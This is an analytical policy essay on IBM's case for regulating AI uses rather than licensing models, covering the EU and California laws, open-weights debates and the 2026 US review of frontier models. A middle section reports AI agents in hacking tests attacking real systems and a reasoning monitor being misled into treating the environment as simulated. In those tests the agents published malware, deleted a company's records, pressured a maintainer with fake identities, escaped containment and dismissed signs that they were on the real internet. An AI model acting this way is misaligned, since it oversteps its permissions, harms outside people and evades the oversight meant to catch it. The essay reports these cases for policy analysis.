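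Gebru and colleagues objected especially to a clause in the version of the Act that EU governments had agreed. The clause let a developer avoid the duties by stating in its instructions that nobody should use the model for high-risk purposes, unless the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared this to privacy notices, which usually fail to inform anyone.

Their rules would reach much further than a licence for frontier models, covering any AI that people can adapt to different high-risk uses, including ordinary statistical models that help to allocate welfare benefits. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that the brief does not deal separately with open-source AI, so small open-source projects might have faced the same duties as Google. The brief also demands rigorous evaluation before release but says that no settled standard of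 evaluation exists, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do to comply. Still, it answers IBM better than the licensing proposals do on everyday harms such as bias and leaked personal data, because it does not depend on predictions about future models.

### Montgomery's alternative to a new agency

Montgomery's answers to the senators were less firm than IBM's official position. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so". He then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, and she replied, "some of them potentially, yes", before returning to the need to define risks. Graham, who had just compared AI to nuclear power, said he could not understand why IBM saw no need for an agency.

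Senator Cory Booker later got a different answer when he asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. She said "Oh, absolutely". When he asked whether Congress should try to design one, she replied that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks, and ended with "So, yes". American Banker reported that she had tempered her earlier answer. It is unclear how much she meant to concede, since most of her second reply to Booker was about resources rather than a new body.

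She left less room for doubt the following week, in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, an article for The Hill. A new agency would take years to set up, she argued, and would then add red tape and overlap with existing regulators. It would also know nothing about the industries in which people use AI. The Federal Railroad Administration already understands railways, so it should oversee AI on the railways. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency", and proposed four steps:

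- Agencies would use their existing powers over AI in their own fields. The road safety agency, for example, would regulate self-driving cars.
- Congress would pay for more AI expertise and let agencies work with businesses and universities.
- A new AI Center of Competence would advise the agencies but would not regulate anyone.
- A national privacy or AI law would give people rights over their data. It would also forbid consequential decisions influenced by AI unless the use was transparent and came with basic information about the model's training and its performance in tests for bias.

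This plan is sensible for railways, cars and loans. Senator Chris Coons had already objected at the hearing that existing agencies lacked money and many of the powers they needed, and the plan addresses at least the lack of money. It is less clear whether the plan would be quicker, because dozens of agencies would be competing for the same few experts.

The plan does little about the harms that supporters of licensing had in mind. The road safety agency can examine a self-driving car, but has no reason to ask whether a chatbot could help someone design a pathogen. The Center of Competence might employ people who could answer that question, but it would have no power to delay a model's release.

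### Krishna's case against licences

Krishna argued directly against licensing that autumn in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). He added a third principle to IBM's positions on risky uses and liability, which was to support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. He wrote that such a regime would raise costs, slow innovation, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, "cement the market power of a few players" and risk regulatory capture.

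Supporters of licensing had similar worries. Marcus told the senators that rules could keep out the "little players" while achieving nothing, and Altman said the pressure should fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, not start-ups. Their solution was to set a high threshold for requiring a licence. A rule that covers only models costing tens of millions of dollars to train hardly affects a start-up that could never afford to train one. But training gets cheaper, and a threshold that regulators fail to raise would eventually catch smaller developers too. Regulators might also lower the threshold after a scare.

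Krishna's objection is strongest for open-weight models near the frontier. A high threshold does not protect a developer like Meta, which has plenty of money but cannot promise to withdraw a model after releasing it. A strict licence might in practice forbid open release of the most capable models, leaving their users dependent on the few companies that sell access to closed ones.

The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable but does not favour IBM's plan as clearly as Krishna suggests. Senator Hawley said at the hearing that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he was referring to existing agencies, which Montgomery wanted to regulate AI. Companies would have more reason to capture a licensing agency, though, since whoever influences it can keep competitors out of the market altogether.

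### Were chips ever licensed?

Krishna's main precedent was his comparison with computer chips, whose use governments regulate but whose invention they never licensed.

The history is broadly right, but the licensing proposals covered only very large training runs and the release of the resulting models. Researchers could still have invented new methods and trained ordinary models without permission. Releasing a model is also more like selling a chip than inventing one, and governments do restrict chip sales. Since 2022 the United States has required export licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and which chips need one depends largely on their technical performance. This rule is partly about where chips are used, which fits Krishna's account, but it also restricts products based on how powerful they are, which IBM opposes for models.

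Chips also differ from models. A manufacturer designs a chip to a specification and knows what it does, whereas a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, or after millions of people have tried it. Making an advanced chip requires a very expensive factory, and customs officers can stop a shipment. Microsoft, by contrast, described moving a model's weights across borders as "trivial".

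The better comparison depends on what the model can do. The chip is a fair analogy for a model that writes emails and summarises documents, and Anderljung and colleagues would not have licensed that kind of model either. The registered pathogen is a closer analogy for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because possessing such a model is already dangerous. Krishna's analogy relies on the disputed assumption that frontier models will stay in the first group.

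### The AI Alliance and the open-weights letter

IBM continued to promote openness in December 2023, when it and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that supports open AI development. Both companies had commercial reasons to favour open models, Meta because it published its own and IBM because it owned Red Hat, an open-source software business.

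By July 2026 the coalition was much broader. IBM was one of 25 original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Nvidia and dated July 24. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Politicians in Washington had responded with talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard also noted that wider use of open models could increase sales for chip makers such as Nvidia.

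The signatories argue that open-weight models increase competition because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on them without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers, they say, keep control of their data and can change supplier. In their view, competition then spreads from models to chips, cloud services and applications, and prices fall. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the use of one model's output to train another.

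The signatories make a more ambitious argument about safety. They say that closed models can be hacked or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they argue, let many more researchers look for weaknesses and give network defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

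That concession weakens the comparison with open-source software, which much of the letter relies on. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it, but a criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a safer version. The argument about defenders is convincing for computer security, where they can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. It is less convincing for biology, where a vaccine can take far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

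Microsoft's signature is the most surprising. In 2023 it had supported licences for highly capable models and written that many experts considered secrecy about weights essential for security. Three years later it was leading a campaign that argued openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". Its emphasis had moved a long way towards IBM's, though its two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since the letter never mentions licences and a licensing regime could permit some open releases.

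OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Anthropic were not among the original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). All except Anthropic had signed by August 3, when Microsoft's copy showed more than 270 signatories. Mozilla and Hugging Face had signed from the start, and policy staff at both had signed AI Now's brief in 2023, so supporting open weights evidently does not rule out supporting duties on developers.

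Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter, as Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. On July 28 Amodei also signed a separate letter with more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had sided with IBM on open weights. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development.

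## The points of disagreement and the evidence since 2023

IBM and the supporters of licensing disagree partly about facts: whether a model can do harm before anyone puts it to use, whether developers or deployers are better able to prevent the harm, and whether licences would mainly hurt small companies and open models. Both sides had to guess in 2023. There is now some evidence on each question, though it is better on the first than on the last.

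### Does harm arise only in use?

IBM argues that harm depends on how a model is used. If so, a model still in the laboratory should not endanger anyone outside, and regulation need not begin until a bank or a hospital adopts it. Supporters of licensing expected some danger before release and wanted oversight to start at the training stage.

The most useful evidence comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic, which runs such exercises before releasing a model, published an analysis of the incidents in September 2026. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database. Another model attacked a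 real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, had a similar experience in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

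*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

IBM could reply that a test is itself a use with a responsible operator. This reply has good support. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't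 test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. By October, AISI (2026) was advising that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. IBM favours this kind of rule, which tells an operator how to handle a risky use.

But accepting this reply means conceding a good deal, because the operator of such a test is often the developer. A rule about testing is therefore a rule for developers before release, when there may not yet be any deployer to regulate. Knowing the use also helped less than IBM's argument assumes, since the testers knew what they were using the models for and still did not foresee what the models would do. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Not every incident began with an open connection, either. Martin noted that in another case OpenAI's agents had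 found a way out of containment.

In April, Anthropic had decided not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had jumped so far. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare.

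Any harm from Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have come from its use, since someone has to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model based on what it could do, before any harm occurred. This supports the licensing side's view of when to act, though not its view of where harm comes from. IBM can point out that Anthropic held the model back without a licensing law, although a less cautious company could have released it.

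A fuller record of incidents would help settle the question. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, while AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside tests. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. IBM's reply is probably good enough if intrusions stop once testers isolate and monitor their exercises properly, but if models keep getting out of well-built test environments, rules that apply only from deployment start too late.

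### Who can prevent the harm, the developer or the deployer?

IBM expects deployers to prevent most harm, while supporters of licensing look to the developer.

The test incidents give the developer's side some support. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the transcripts and found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A company that rents access to the model gets this protection without building it. But developers' safeguards can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's environment as simulated.

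Developers can also act after release if they run the model on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. A fraudster who uses Claude directly is the deployer and will not carry out an impact assessment. The developer may be the only other party who can see the misuse. How well this works is harder to judge, because a company can't report the operations it failed to detect.

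A filter against hacking does not help a loan applicant rejected because a bank's system marks down people from certain neighbourhoods, and the bank still holds the lending records. Which party should act therefore depends on the harm. The AI Alliance came close to saying this in its 2025 comments to California, where it asked that each party focus on the risks "it is best placed to understand, address, and mitigate". Applied consistently, that principle would give developers some fairly heavy duties. But the group also asked California to explain why it needed new AI rules, arguing that existing laws can often cover new areas and that the guidelines were already "complex and fragmented".

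### Three laws for developers

Legislators have not accepted IBM's advice to concentrate on deployers, but they have not adopted licences for training either. The EU's AI Act and two California bills all put duties on developers:

| Law | Models covered | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
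| California's SB 1047 (passed in 2024, vetoed) | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with most duties falling on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers |

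The EU's law also has the rules on high-risk uses that IBM praised, but its duties for general-purpose models, which fit IBM's theory less well, began to apply first, in August 2025. The main rules for high-risk uses were due a year later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for hiring, credit and similar decisions until as late as December 2027.

In 2025 IBM signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act. Meta, its partner in the AI Alliance, refused to sign. IBM's signature suggests that it found the Act's duties bearable, but doesn't show that it thinks they are wise, because they bind developers whether or not they sign.

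California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for reasons much like IBM's. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. This second objection is an argument against measuring danger by size, and could be used to justify regulating more models as easily as regulating none.

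Newsom then consulted a group of experts, whose draft report prompted the AI Alliance's comments, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. The law requires developers to disclose information rather than seek permission, so it resembles the technical disclosure that Montgomery had recommended to the Senate. But whether it applies depends on the amount of computing power, not on what the model is for. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which addresses some of the risks that the 2026 incidents exposed.

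SB 53 might not survive the federal preemption that Montgomery wanted. Some proposals to override state AI laws would spare "generally applicable" ones. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because the law imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies.

The incident reports that both laws require could eventually show who was able to prevent each harm, but only if they describe what the deployer knew and which safeguards the developer had offered, as well as what went wrong.

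### Do licences entrench large firms and harm open models?

Krishna predicted in 2023 that licences would protect the biggest companies and burden smaller and open-source developers. Supporters of licensing expected a high threshold to exempt nearly all developers.

In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, made the most careful case for IBM's side in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as search engines, and found little evidence that it was large. Studies had claimed that language models could provide dangerous information about bioweapons, but the same information was on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. The researchers thought screening the customers of companies that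 sell genetic material might work better. For disinformation, the main obstacle was spreading it, so online platforms were a better target for policy than models.

Open models that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented have caused well-documented harm. But those models need so little computing power that a licensing requirement for the largest models would not cover them. Licensing, and liability for what other people do with a model, would also burden open developers most, since they cannot control modified copies.

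*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported a fair amount of agreement among 18 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They also agreed that some future models might need more restrictive release, for instance first to a small group and then gradually to others.

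Some later evidence still favours openness. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This version fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling, and added only slightly to what existing open models could do in biology. The test measured marginal risk directly, although OpenAI had an interest in the result. The finding applies only to models of similar capability.

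The evidence on hacking had changed by 2026. Bommasani and colleagues had expected AI to help defenders as well as attackers, and Mythos Preview did help defenders find vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's plan depended on letting defenders use the model first, whereas an open release gives it to everyone on the same day. The filters that would have blocked the test incidents also do little if the person running the model can leave them out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

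The 2023 finding may not hold for an open model as capable as Mythos, and the danger of Mythos does not show that weaker open models add much risk. A good test would compare what people of similar skill could do with an open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or only a search engine. Researchers would have to repeat the test as the models improved.

Even a well-justified licensing requirement for open models might face constitutional problems in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections.

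### American model review in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave the United States something like a licensing regime without a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security nevertheless saw the order as groundwork for a mandatory system, because a regulator would need such a benchmark.

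Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it caused the public to lose access altogether. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

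Commentators with different politics called this licensing. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had predicted in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice, and by late June considered the prediction correct. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

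The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

Altman, like Anderljung and colleagues, wanted a regulator with known thresholds and independent experts, so that developers would know in advance what they had to show. This episode is therefore not a fair test of their proposals. It is better evidence of what happens without legislation. A government alarmed by a model will find some power to use, and in this case the available power was export controls. The Commerce Department is an existing agency, so IBM's plan to leave AI to existing agencies offers no obvious protection against this.

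The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Krishna had feared that the burden would fall mainly on small companies, but the two developers known to have been delayed were among the largest. The government, however, gained influence over who could use a new model first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. The Center for American Progress worried that a president could give one political party early access, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. It had no evidence that either had happened, but secret rules would make it difficult to find out.

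Congress could replace this arrangement with a public one. According to Tech Policy Press, a proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

### Krishna's view in May 2026

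Shortly before the June order, Krishna told FOX Business that it would serve everybody very well if government officials checking new models for national security risks reached their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks". He said a "bloated bureaucracy" would make it harder for the United States to win the AI race.

This departs from IBM's position in 2023. Montgomery had warned senators against regulating AI apart from its applications, and a security review examines a model before most of its applications exist. Krishna had opposed licences partly because they would slow innovation, and a review of a few weeks also slows it a little. But in May he did not endorse licences or say that the government should be able to forbid a release, and in the same interview he repeated that regulators govern the use of AI. A company can consistently accept a quick, voluntary review and oppose a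 licence requirement.

Speed is not much of a safeguard, however. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of its broad launch. Both periods fit within Krishna's few weeks, but neither company could use published criteria to predict or challenge the decision, because there were none. His 2023 warning about regulatory capture is more relevant here than his remark about delay, because a company with friends in government has the most to gain when nobody else can see the rules.
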